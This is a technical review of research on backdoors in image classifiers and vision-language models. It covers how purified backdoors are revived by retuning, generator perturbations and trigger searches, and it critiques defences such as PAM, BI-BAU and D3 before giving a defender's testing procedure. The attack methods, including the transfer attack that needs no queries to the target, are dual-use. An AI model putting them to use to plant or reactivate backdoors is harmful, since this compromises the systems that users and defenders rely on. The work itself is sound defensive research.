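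| Use the finished generator | Permission to submit an image |

Whoever planted the backdoor could carry out the third step. The first two are harder because they require the purified model's weights, and the attack was meant to work without them. In principle an attacker could estimate the gradients from queries, but Min and colleagues describe no such procedure, and it could take a very large number of queries. The generator is trained on 1,000 images in each of 50 epochs. Testing each of an image's 3,072 colour values separately, every time the image appears, would take more than 150 million queries.

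An attacker without the weights could instead purify a copy of the backdoored model, train a generator against that copy, and hope that the generator's perturbations also work on the defender's model. Min and colleagues tested this by applying perturbations made for one purification method to models purified by the others. Average ASR was 32.1%, less than half of the 68% reached with full access.

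Even 32.1% may overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The purified models presumably all came from the same backdoored model, which an attacker who only added poisoned images to someone's training data would not have had. But an attacker who correctly guessed the defender's method might do better, and Min and colleagues expect that further work could improve the transfer.

### Has the generator found the old backdoor?

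Min and colleagues argue that the perturbations are the input-space equivalent of the weight changes that would reactivate the backdoor, rather than ordinary adversarial examples. They cite as evidence that the perturbations work only on triggered images and only on purified models, but both facts have other possible explanations.

The generator takes the whole image as input, including the trigger, so it could learn to detect the checkerboard patch and produce an adversarial pattern when the patch is present and almost no perturbation otherwise. The attack would then work even if the purified model retained nothing about the trigger. A simple check is to compute the perturbation for a frog image with the trigger and add it to the same image without the trigger. If the model still outputs "airplane", the trigger's only role was to make the generator produce the adversarial pattern.

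The attack's low success rate on clean models results partly from the training, because the second term rewards the generator for not fooling a model that resists the backdoor. Any two classifiers differ somewhat, and an optimiser may find patterns that fool one and not the other. A tester could measure this by running the attack on two clean models, training the generator to fool the first but not the second. If the attack succeeded, a low success rate on clean models would not be evidence of a backdoor.

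A little algebra shows why matching the retuned model's output is weak evidence too. If retuning changes the weights by Δ*W*, the class scores change by about *J*_WΔ*W*, where the matrix *J*_W holds the sensitivity of each score to each weight. A perturbation δ changes the scores by about *J*_xδ. The generator therefore looks for a δ with

*J*_xδ ≈ *J*_WΔ*W*.

On CIFAR-10 this is a system of ten equations, one for each class, in 3,072 unknowns, so it nearly always has many solutions, whatever produced the right-hand side. Only the limit of 16/255 on the perturbation narrows them down, and ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers typically fail under adversarial perturbations half that size.

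The attack also depends on retuning. In further experiments with other poisoning rates and networks, Min and colleagues left out purified models whose ASR stayed low after retuning, because the generator would have had no revived backdoor to imitate.

### Searching for a better trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu, who also devised the backdoor existence coefficient, do without a retuned model. They look for one small change Δ to the original trigger ξ that works on every image. If *x*′ is an image carrying the altered trigger ξ + Δ, *t* the target label and *p*_k the probability that the model gives to class *k*, the objective is

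min over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of Σ [*L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*) − λ log(1 − max over *k* ≠ *t* of *p*_k)].

The first term shrinks as the probability of the target label rises, and the second shrinks as the probability of the most likely other label falls. Suppose the target label is "airplane", and the model gives a frog image with the trigger a probability of 0.10 for "airplane" and 0.85 for "frog". With λ = 1, as in the paper, the terms are 2.30 and 1.90, which add up to 4.20. If a change to the trigger makes the probabilities 0.70 and 0.20, the total drops to 0.58.

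How the attacker finds Δ depends on the access available:

- In the white-box setting, the attacker can read the weights but not change them, and follows the gradient.
- In the query-only setting, the attacker sees the model's output scores. The search changes a random square of the pattern, keeps the change if the total error falls, and tries again.
- In the transfer setting, the attacker never queries the target. The attacker purifies copies of the backdoored model in three ways, finds a pattern that works on all three and uses it on a model purified by another method.

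The name of Min and colleagues' attack suggests that it needs only queries to the model, but finding one pattern could take up to ten million of them, because the attack used 1,000 triggered images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. With the Blended trigger, success depended little on the number of images, so an attacker could probably manage with fewer.

In the first two settings, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 brightness levels. In the transfer setting, the square root of the sum of the squared changes could be at most 1. An attacker who spreads the changes evenly over the image can shift each value by fewer than five levels, but can make larger changes to a few pixels instead.

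### Results on purified and clean models

The experiments covered nine backdoor types, eight purification methods, four datasets and three networks. The largest set of experiments used CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poisoning rate, with seven backdoor types: BadNets, Blended, LF, SSBA, IAD, WaNet and Trojan. In Trojan, the attacker computes a patch that activates chosen neurons. The purification method NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to reproduce the copy's internal activity. The table gives mean ASR over these seven backdoor types.

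| Model | Original trigger | White-box | Query-only | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% | 99.16% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% | 99.51% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% | 85.18% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% | – |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% | 80.55% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% | 70.33% |
| Clean model | – | 85.00% | 56.98% | – |

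The dash for FT-SAM replaces a printed mean of 84.77%. All seven figures averaged to get that mean are identical to the white-box figures for I-BAU, so they are almost certainly a copying error.

Averaged over the six methods, ASR rose by 76.94 points in the white-box setting and 42.95 in the query-only setting. However, some purified models had never lost their backdoor. Neural Cleanse left ASR with the original trigger at 97% or more in four of its seven combinations, and it was above 10% in ten of the 42 combinations overall. In the other 32, mean ASR rose from 2.3% to 92.1% in the white-box setting and to 55.5% in the query-only setting.

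The query-only search gives inconsistent results. Against FST it reached 82.97% with Blended but 1.16% with LF, where the unaltered trigger had scored 5.43%. It did worse than the unaltered trigger in six of the 42 combinations, and in those cases an attacker would keep the unaltered trigger.

Transfer worked better than querying for every method with usable figures. This is worrying for defenders because transfer gives them no suspicious queries to notice. It also did far better than Min and colleagues' 32.1%, perhaps because a pattern that must work on three purified models depends less on the details of any one. It still failed at times, reaching only 15.56% for IAD after SAU and 21.79% for Trojan after FST.

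A low white-box success rate doesn't guarantee safety either. For IAD after I-BAU, the white-box search reached 21.78%, but a transferred pattern reached 99.77%. The two patterns were subject to different limits, so an auditor who tried only the white-box search would have missed the transferred pattern.

The last row of the table shows that the same white-box search succeeded on 85.00% of images on a clean model, which has no backdoor to reactivate. Success in the other rows therefore doesn't by itself show that a backdoor was reactivated. Zhu, Liang and Wu made this comparison on four combinations of network and dataset. In the table, Res18 stands for PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG for VGG19-BN.

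| Setting | White-box, clean | White-box, purified | Query-only, clean | Query-only, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| Res18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| Res18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

Purified models were more vulnerable than the clean model in every setting, as Zhu, Liang and Wu conclude. But on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the difference is only 8.9 points with access to the weights and 3.0 with queries alone. The query-only difference also depends on including the models that purification had failed to repair. Without them, the purified models average 55.5%, slightly below the clean model, though over a somewhat different mix of triggers. The headline rise of 42.95 points on CIFAR-10 is therefore poor evidence of surviving backdoors.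 The differences on Tiny-ImageNet, 31.3 and 26.8 points, are much better evidence.

As with retuning, the fair control would be a clean model purified the same way. For example, SAU resembles adversarial training, which could explain why its models resisted the query-only search better than the clean model did.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also attacked CLIP models with backdoors that made them label triggered images "banana". In models purified with CleanCLIP, the attack raised the mean ASR over four backdoor types from 26.84% to 80.46% with access to the weights, and to 70.19% by transfer. Every backdoor still had an ASR of at least 17% before the attack, so the experiment shows how to strengthen a partly working backdoor rather than revive a disabled one.

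### Comparison with ordinary adversarial patterns

If the search only exploits a general weakness, starting from the original trigger should not particularly help it. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore compared their altered triggers with universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns computed from scratch to push all images towards one label. They report in their conference slides that, on purified models, a search that starts from the original trigger reaches a high ASR sooner, and that the altered trigger holds up better against random noise added to the image.

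The faster search is the more useful finding, because it suggests that the trigger still moves the purified model's output partway towards the target label. But the altered trigger also changes the image more, since the limit ρ applies only to Δ and not to the original trigger. That larger change could make the search easier and the result more robust in any model. The similar activations reported in the slides have a comparable problem, because both images contain the same trigger.

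A clean model would be a useful control here too. If starting the search from the trigger speeds it up in the purified model but not in the clean one, the purified model has retained something about that trigger. As in retuning, another control would be to start the search from triggers of the same kind that the model was never trained on.

### Adding noise to each query

A defender can add fresh random noise to every incoming image, which makes it hard for an attacker testing a small change to tell whether the change or the noise moved the scores. Zhu, Liang and Wu list this defense among the limitations of their attack. The table averages their results over models purified by FST, FT-SAM, I-BAU and SAU. The noise is on the same scale as the 0.05 limit.

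| Noise | Mean clean accuracy | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.0% | 80.8% |
| 0.02 | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 83.0% | 75.7% |
| 0.04 | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| 0.05 | 68.3% | 65.4% |

These figures give little reason for confidence in noise as a defense. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 22.7 points and ASR by 15.3. The lowest ASR for any model in the experiment was 54.40%, although the paper describes the attacks as failing under strong noise. Noise may work poorly partly because the search adds up the error over many images, so much of the randomness cancels out.

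Noise also does not hinder the search in the transfer setting, where the attacker works on private copies. Returning only the label, without scores, would stop the query-only search in its present form but would not stop transfer attacks.

### When an auditor should add this test

If users will fine-tune the model, retuning is the more direct test. If the model will run behind a public service with fixed weights, the realistic threat is an altered image, so the auditor should test for that as well. In that case, the auditor should prioritize the transfer setting, where an attacker needs neither the model's weights nor any queries to it.

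Altering the trigger is also worthwhile when ASR stays low after retuning, as it did for the Blended trigger after ANP at a 1% poisoning rate. Zhu, Liang and Wu's search is suitable here, but Min and colleagues' generator isn't, because it needs a retuned model in which the backdoor works. If retuning has already restored the backdoor and the clean control's ASR stayed low, altering the trigger adds little evidence that part of the backdoor survived purification, though it may still show how vulnerable the model is.

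The size limit has the same role here as the number of poisoned images in retuning. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that with a large enough limit, ASR approached 100% on every purified model. An auditor should therefore find a limit at which the search mostly fails on a clean model, then apply it to the purified model. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, this limit is well below 0.05.

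## Purifying a model so that the backdoor stays out

Standard purification methods lower the attack success rate (ASR), but retuning the model on a few poisoned images usually raises it again. Min and colleagues designed path-aware minimization (PAM) to prevent this by training the model to classify triggered images correctly even when its weights move partway back towards those of the backdoored model.

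### How PAM works

PAM needs the backdoored model, a small clean set and an estimate of the trigger.

1. Run BTI-DBF on the backdoored model to produce images with an estimated trigger. Give them their true labels and add them to the clean images.
2. Copy the backdoored weights *W*₀. The copy, *W*, is the model that PAM will purify.
3. Draw a batch from the combined images.
4. Calculate the difference *W*_d = *W*₀ − *W*, which points from the current weights towards the backdoored ones.
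5. Find the point at distance ρ in that direction, *W̃* = *W* + ρ*W*_d/‖*W*_d‖.
6. Calculate the gradient *g* of the error on the batch at *W̃*.
7. Apply that gradient to the current weights, *W* ← *W* − η*g*, where η is the learning rate.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for a fixed number of iterations.

Suppose a network has only two weights. The backdoored model is at (0, 0), the current model is at (3, 4) and ρ is 0.5. The vector from the current model to the backdoored model is (−3, −4), which has length 5. Scaling it to length ρ gives a step of (−0.3, −0.4), so PAM calculates the gradient at (2.7, 3.6). If the gradient there is (−1, −2) and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weights are (3, 4) + (0.1, 0.2) = (3.1, 4.2). The distance from the backdoored model has grown from 5 to about 5.2.

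The formula doesn't guarantee this growth, since a gradient of (1, 2) would have brought the model closer. Min and colleagues expect the model to move away because ASR is higher at the point where PAM takes the gradient. The images with the estimated trigger should cause a larger error there, and reducing that error should move the model away from the backdoor.

In the first iteration, the current weights still equal the backdoored ones, so *W*_d is zero and step 5 divides zero by zero. Min and colleagues do not say how they handle this. A natural solution is to add a tiny constant to the length. *W̃* then equals *W*, and PAM starts with one ordinary gradient step at the backdoored weights. In the next few iterations, PAM can step too far. If the model has only reached (0.03, 0.04), a step of 0.5 towards the origin overshoots it and ends at (−0.27, −0.36). PAM takes its gradient between the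 two models only once they are more than ρ apart.

PAM also simplifies the gradient. *W̃* depends on *W* directly and through the direction of the step, and PAM ignores the second dependence. If *u* is the direction *W*_d/‖*W*_d‖ and *d* the distance ‖*W*_d‖, the exact gradient would be

*g* − (ρ/*d*)(*g* − ⟨*u*, *g*⟩*u*).

This keeps the part of *g* along the path and multiplies the perpendicular part by 1 − ρ/*d*, which is 0.9 in the example. The simplification therefore matters little once the model is far from the backdoored weights.

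Unlike sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), PAM does not have to search for a nearby point with a high error, so it needs one fewer gradient calculation per iteration. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, combining BTI-DBF's images with SAM did not keep the backdoors out, while with PAM, ASR after retuning was at most 8.31%.

### PAM's results after retuning

The table gives ASR after retuning for every setting in which Min and colleagues tested PAM.

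| Dataset and network | Poisoning rate | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1% | 1.74% | 0.47% | 3.45% | – | 1.89% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5% | 3.90% | 2.69% | 3.31% | 8.31% | 4.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | 1.47% | 7.44% | 2.63% | 3.37% | 3.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5% | 1.46% | 0.64% | 14.23% | 3.54% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 5% | 3.04% | 1.94% | 3.72% | 9.39% | 4.52% |
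| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5% | 0.76% | 0.13% | 1.95% | – | 0.95% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5% | 7.81% | 0.37% | 14.26% | – | 7.48% |

None of the 25 results is above 15%, whereas the standard methods ended above 50% in 96 of 111 cases. On CIFAR-100, PAM's mean is about the same as the clean model's, 0.85%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the backdoors in the PAM models had started to return. The BadNet trigger rose from 0.06% to 7.81% and SSBA from 4.47% to 14.26%, while the clean model's mean after retuning is 1.36%.

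Min and colleagues describe these results as an average ASR below 4.5% across all three datasets. The three ResNet-18 means at a 5% poisoning rate do average 4.33%, but the mean for Tiny-ImageNet is well above 4.5% and the mean for CIFAR-10 is slightly above it.

They also put the loss of clean accuracy at around two points. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate, mean clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%, about the same as after BTI-DBF alone. The loss was larger on the harder datasets, at 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, where exact purification lost about half as much.

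### Choosing ρ without knowing the trigger

The step length ρ controls the balance between resistance to retuning and clean accuracy. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 with the Blended trigger on CIFAR-10.

| ρ | Clean accuracy before retuning | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
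| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

ASR after retuning falls from about 10% to under 3% as ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, although Min and colleagues call the performance relatively insensitive to ρ above 0.3. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers clean accuracy by more than a point and barely reduces ASR further.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Min and colleagues used a ρ of 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNet and LC. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot choose ρ according to the attack, so Min and colleagues suggest choosing a ρ that keeps clean accuracy, which the defender can measure, above a threshold such as 92%.

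For the Blended model in the table, the largest ρ this rule allows is 0.7, which gives an ASR of 2.62% after retuning. The rule would therefore have worked here, although Min and colleagues used 0.5. A fixed threshold of 92% does not suit every model. The backdoored DenseNet-161 models started with a mean accuracy of 89.60%, so they would need a relative threshold, such as two points below the starting accuracy.

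On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Min and colleagues used a ρ of 0.4 throughout, but they do not report CIFAR-10 results with one setting for all triggers. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet results are therefore closer to what a defender could expect, and they include PAM's best and worst means.

### Removing a backdoor as a kind of forgetting

PAM grew out of measurements along the path between two models. Zhu and colleagues approach the same problem through continual learning, the study of networks that learn several tasks in succession. Such networks often forget an earlier task while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting is usually unwanted, but here the defender wants the network to forget one task and keep another.

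Zhu and colleagues treat the history of a purified model as three tasks. The network learns to classify ordinary images, then learns the backdoor, then learns the repair. Call the weights after these tasks θ_c, θ_b and θ_u. They assume that a change in the weights changes the output for an image *x* in proportion to a fixed gradient ∇*f*(*x*), which is a good approximation for very wide networks. The purified model's output then differs from the clean model's by

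⟨∇*f*(*x*), (θ_u − θ_b) + (θ_b − θ_c)⟩.

Complete backdoor unlearning, the strict standard that they proposed, requires this difference to be zero for ordinary and triggered images alike. For triggered images, it is zero if the repair reverses the weight change that created the backdoor:

θ_u − θ_b = −(θ_b − θ_c).

For ordinary images, the backdoor made almost no difference, so the repair should make none either:

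⟨∇*f*(*x*), θ_u − θ_b⟩ = 0.

According to Zhu and colleagues, the repair task should be orthogonal to the clean task and aligned with the backdoor task, meaning that it works along the same directions as the backdoor task but with the opposite sign.

Suppose one weight affects only ordinary images and another affects only triggered ones. The clean model has weights (5, 0) and the backdoored model has weights (5, 3). The ideal repair adds (0, −3), which restores the clean model. Adding (−1, −3) also removes the backdoor but damages ordinary classification. Adding (0, −2) may stop the trigger from changing the label, but it leaves a third of the backdoor's weight change, which retuning can build on.

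Some attacks make the two conditions conflict. If the backdoor had also changed the first weight and left the model at (6, 3), fully reversing it would require a repair of (−1, −3), which changes a weight that ordinary images depend on. Repairing only the second weight would leave part of the backdoor in place. Zhu and colleagues say such attacks, including Refool, SIG and Narcissus, have low orthogonality.

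They call their conditions necessary, but the derivation shows only that reversing the backdoor's weight change is sufficient. The difference in outputs is also zero whenever the combined weight change is at right angles to the gradients of the images in question, and a network with 11 million weights has many such changes. A full reversal would return the weights to those of the clean model, which resists the retuning attack, but another solution could give the same outputs and leave the model easy to retune.

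The order of the tasks is also a simplification, because a network usually learns the backdoor first. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, ASR peaked within five epochs of ordinary training on poisoned data, while clean accuracy rose gradually. They then trained one network on the backdoor before the clean task and another in the reverse order, mixing a few images from the other task into each stage. Both networks reached similar clean accuracy and ASR. This result supports treating the order as interchangeable, but they tested only the BadNets trigger on ResNet-18.

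### How BI-BAU applies this account

Zhu and colleagues derive a rule for choosing the images used to repair a backdoored model. The backdoored model should assign them to the target label, and a clean model should classify them correctly. Images with the real trigger meet both conditions. A defender has neither the trigger nor a clean model, so Zhu and colleagues' method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), uses the model under repair in place of the clean one. It alternates between changing the images and changing the model's weights.

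In the first stage, BI-BAU changes each clean image by at most 25 brightness levels out of 255. It takes 20 small steps to maximise

−*L*(*f*_b(*x̃*), *y*_t) − λ₁*L*_kd + λ₂*L*_prior,

where *x̃* is the changed image, *f*_b the backdoored model and *y*_t the target label.

- The first term rewards changes that make the backdoored model give the target label.
- *L*_kd is small when the model under repair still gives *x̃* its true label and responds much as the backdoored model did to the original image.
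- *L*_prior rewards changes that move the image's features in the direction in which the backdoored model's final layer differs from the current one. A setting *k* between 0 and 1 limits how much of the original features this may sacrifice.

In the second stage, BI-BAU trains the model on the ordinary and the changed images, all with their true labels, and adds two terms:

γ₁ / (1 + *D*_u) + γ₂*D*_c.

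*D*_u and *D*_c measure how far the weights have moved from those of the backdoored model. *D*_u emphasizes weights that affect the outputs on changed images, and *D*_c emphasizes weights that affect the outputs on ordinary ones. The first fraction falls from 1 to 0.5 as *D*_u rises from 0 to 1, and to 0.1 when *D*_u reaches 9, so it pushes the model away from the backdoor strongly at first and then more weakly. The second term limits changes to the weights that ordinary classification needs.

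When the target label is unknown, BI-BAU looks for changes that make the backdoored model give any wrong label. Zhu and colleagues call this the untargeted version. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it did better than the targeted version.

In an experiment with four backdoor types, adversarial training alone ended with a mean ASR of 65.67% after retuning. Adding only the two terms that protect ordinary classification, *L*_kd and *D*_c, gave 74.62%. Adding only the two that target the backdoor, *L*_prior and the fraction with *D*_u, gave 6.82%, though clean accuracy fell from 85.12% to 80.82%. Using all four gave an ASR of 5.50% and a clean accuracy of 84.16%. The terms that target the backdoor therefore account for the low ASR, but one changes the images and the other changes the weights, and the experiment did not test them separately.

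### PAM and BI-BAU on ten backdoor types

Zhu and colleagues retuned models purified by PAM and by BI-BAU and compared them with models purified by exact purification, which they call idealised backdoor unlearning. The table gives ASR (%) before and after retuning for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the untargeted version of BI-BAU.

| Trigger | Exact purification, after | PAM | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
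| BadNets | 0.0 | 0.0 → 58.1 | 2.7 → 3.6 |
| Blended | 0.0 | 0.4 → 20.0 | 0.1 → 4.3 |
| SSBA | 26.1 | 5.8 → 1.9 | 2.1 → 7.0 |
| WaNet | 0.1 | 20.3 → 19.4 | 1.3 → 12.8 |
| Refool | 70.8 | 6.7 → 82.5 | 1.4 → 11.6 |
| IAD | 0.8 | 8.3 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 7.0 |
| SIG | 0.0 | 4.0 → 69.6 | 0.5 → 33.8 |
| Narcissus | 2.6 | 0.0 → 72.7 | 9.9 → 20.9 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.0 | 54.7 → 72.5 | 2.5 → 4.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.0 | 28.4 → 45.6 | 14.9 → 19.0 |
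| Mean | 10.04 | 12.86 → 45.18 | 3.91 → 12.48 |

BI-BAU's mean ASR after retuning is 12.48%, close to the 10.04% for exact purification, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that BI-BAU removes backdoors almost completely. But the ASR is distributed differently across triggers. After exact purification, Refool and SSBA account for nearly all of it. On the other eight triggers, exact purification averages 0.4% and BI-BAU 13.3%. On SIG, BI-BAU's ASR is 33.77%, compared with 0.00% for exact purification.

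PAM disabled Refool, SIG and Narcissus at first, but retuning brought their ASR back to between 70% and 83%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to BTI-DBF, which has trouble reconstructing triggers that overlap with ordinary features. SIG and Narcissus fit this explanation, because their ASR stayed below 3% after exact purification, in which the defender uses the real trigger. Refool does not fit it well, since its ASR returned to 70.80% even after exact purification. Zhu and colleagues did not run PAM with the real trigger in place of the estimated one, which would test the explanation directly.

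Zhu and colleagues' BadNets result also contradicts the original study. Both groups used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a 10% poisoning rate and five poisoned retuning images, but ASR after PAM and retuning was 1.47% in the original study and 58.10% in the later one. Zhu and colleagues do not state which ρ they used, and their retuning set may have contained far fewer clean images. Despite the 58.10% ASR, their text lists BadNets among the backdoors that PAM handles well.

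The next table gives mean ASR after retuning in their other settings. BI-BAU's targeted version requires the target label.

| Setting | Exact purification | PAM | BI-BAU, targeted | BI-BAU, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10.0% | 45.2% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4.2% | 64.6% | 13.5% | 31.9% |
| GTSRB, VGG19 | 0.4% | 31.9% | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | – | – | 18.5% | 19.3% |

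(For the targeted version on GTSRB, the printed mean is 11.26%, apparently because the calculation divided nine results by ten.)

BI-BAU beats PAM in every setting where Zhu and colleagues tested both, but it doesn't always keep the backdoor out. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack success rate against its untargeted version ended at 96.72% for SIG and 66.68% for Narcissus. On the vision transformer, the rate for BadNets rose back to 54.98%.

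On CIFAR-10, BI-BAU's untargeted version also lowered mean clean accuracy from 90.32% to 84.18%, a loss of about six points, compared with three for exact purification. An attacker who knows the method can increase this loss. Zhu and colleagues built such an attack by training the backdoored model to give triggered images the same features as ordinary images of the target class. BI-BAU still kept ASR below 9% after retuning, but clean accuracy dropped from about 92% to 75%, too low for most defenders to use the model.

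The settings raise the same problem as PAM's ρ. Zhu and colleagues set *k* to 0.8 for most backdoors, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the two adaptive attacks. They also changed the learning rate for the harder ones. They give no rule for choosing these settings without knowing which kind of backdoor the model contains, so a defender would probably get somewhat worse results than they report.

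They also support their conclusion with the backdoor existence coefficient, which compares neurons' activations. Both BI-BAU and SAU have low values. With the BadNets trigger, the rescaled coefficients are 0.15 for BI-BAU and 0.17 for SAU, but ASR after retuning is 3.6% for BI-BAU and 96.9% for SAU. A low coefficient therefore can't replace retuning the model as a test of whether the backdoor stays out.

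### Moving away without an estimated trigger

A simpler idea is to push the weights away from the backdoored model without looking for a trigger. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha found support for this by fine-tuning backdoored models on clean images and then following the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. For three of four backdoors, the trigger still worked at the fine-tuned weights. Further along the line, ASR fell sharply and the error on clean images barely changed.

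Their method, D3, minimises

−‖*w* − *w*₀‖ + λ max(0, *L*(θ) − ε),

where *w* is the final linear layer, *w*₀ the same layer in the backdoored model and *L*(θ) the error on clean images. With ε = 0.1, the model can move away freely as long as its average clean error stays below 0.1. Above that, the second term pulls it back. D3 also keeps the length of *w* fixed, because the model could otherwise increase the distance just by scaling up the layer, which would hardly affect its predictions.

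With 2,500 clean images, D3 reduced the mean ASR of seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 to 0.46% and raised mean clean accuracy from 91.04% to 91.93%. Wei and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who trains the original model with SAM so that the backdoor survives small weight changes. At the strongest setting with the Blended trigger, ASR was 91.93% after FT-SAM, 12.64% after FST and 2.74% after D3.

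These experiments measure how well D3 disables a backdoor. The main paper does not include a retuning test, and there is a reason to want one. When *w* and *w*₀ have the same length,

‖*w* − *w*₀‖² = 2‖*w*₀‖² − 2⟨*w*, *w*₀⟩,

so the greatest distance corresponds to the smallest inner product. FST minimises that same inner product under the same constraint, and every FST model that Min and colleagues retuned returned to an ASR above 50%. D3 differs in other ways, including how it treats the clean error, so it might do better. But distance in the final layer is weak evidence of distance in the whole network, where most of the trigger detector may lie.

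Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, adjust the model's class scores instead. Their method first identifies the likely target class. It then trains the model on clean images from the other classes until the target class scores well below the best alternative, so that a trigger has to raise that score much further to change the label. Finally, it removes the inputs to the final layer whose weights for the target class changed most, and fine-tunes the rest. The mean ASR of nine ordinary backdoors fell to 0.53%. Yang and colleagues say the method prevents reactivation in later training, but the main paper has no test with poisoned retuning images. In tests on backdoors designed to activate when a user compresses the model, the ASR after compression was at most 1.54%.

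*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* introduces OrthoPurify, a method for models that take images and produce text. OrthoPurify compares the suspect weight changes with those from brief clean training and subtracts the few directions found only in the suspect changes. It left at most 17% of the squared weight change along those directions, while the four existing defences in the paper's comparison left at least 93%.

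### A procedure for defenders

A defender with a suspect model usually knows neither the trigger nor the target label, and so cannot run the retuning attack on any backdoor already in it. The defender can still test the purification method by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model. The original was not trained on the new trigger, so it can serve as the clean model for that trigger.

1. **Set the limits.** Decide how much clean accuracy the model may lose and how far ASR after retuning may exceed the control's. Divide the clean images into separate sets for purification, retuning and measurement.
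2. **Plant known backdoors.** Make several copies of the suspect model and fine-tune each on images with a different trigger. Include one that is hard to remove, such as SIG, and check that every trigger works.
3. **Purify.** Apply the same method with the same settings to each copy and to the suspect model itself. For PAM, start with a small ρ.
4. **Retune with controls.** Fine-tune each purified copy, and a duplicate of the purified suspect model, on the same few images with the known trigger. Choose a dose that leaves the duplicate's ASR low. Because the duplicate has been through the same purification, this also shows whether the method makes a model easier to poison.
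5. **Compare.** Suppose the known trigger returns to 40% in the copy and reaches 2% in the duplicate. The method has left much of the known backdoor in place and has probably done the same to the unknown one.
6. **Repeat.** Strengthen the setting and purify again from the unpurified weights. Stop when the ASR after retuning is within the limit, or when clean accuracy falls below its own. Keep one trigger aside for a final check, because a defender who tries many settings may find one that works only on the triggers used to choose it.

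The defender should delete all the retuned models, which were trained on poisoned images, and use only the purified suspect model that was never retuned.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than passing one that retunes with the real trigger. The copies learned their backdoors during a short fine-tuning run, but the original backdoor may have formed over the whole of training, and its trigger may be of a kind the defender did not try. If no setting meets both limits, the defender should find another model or collect enough trustworthy images to train one.
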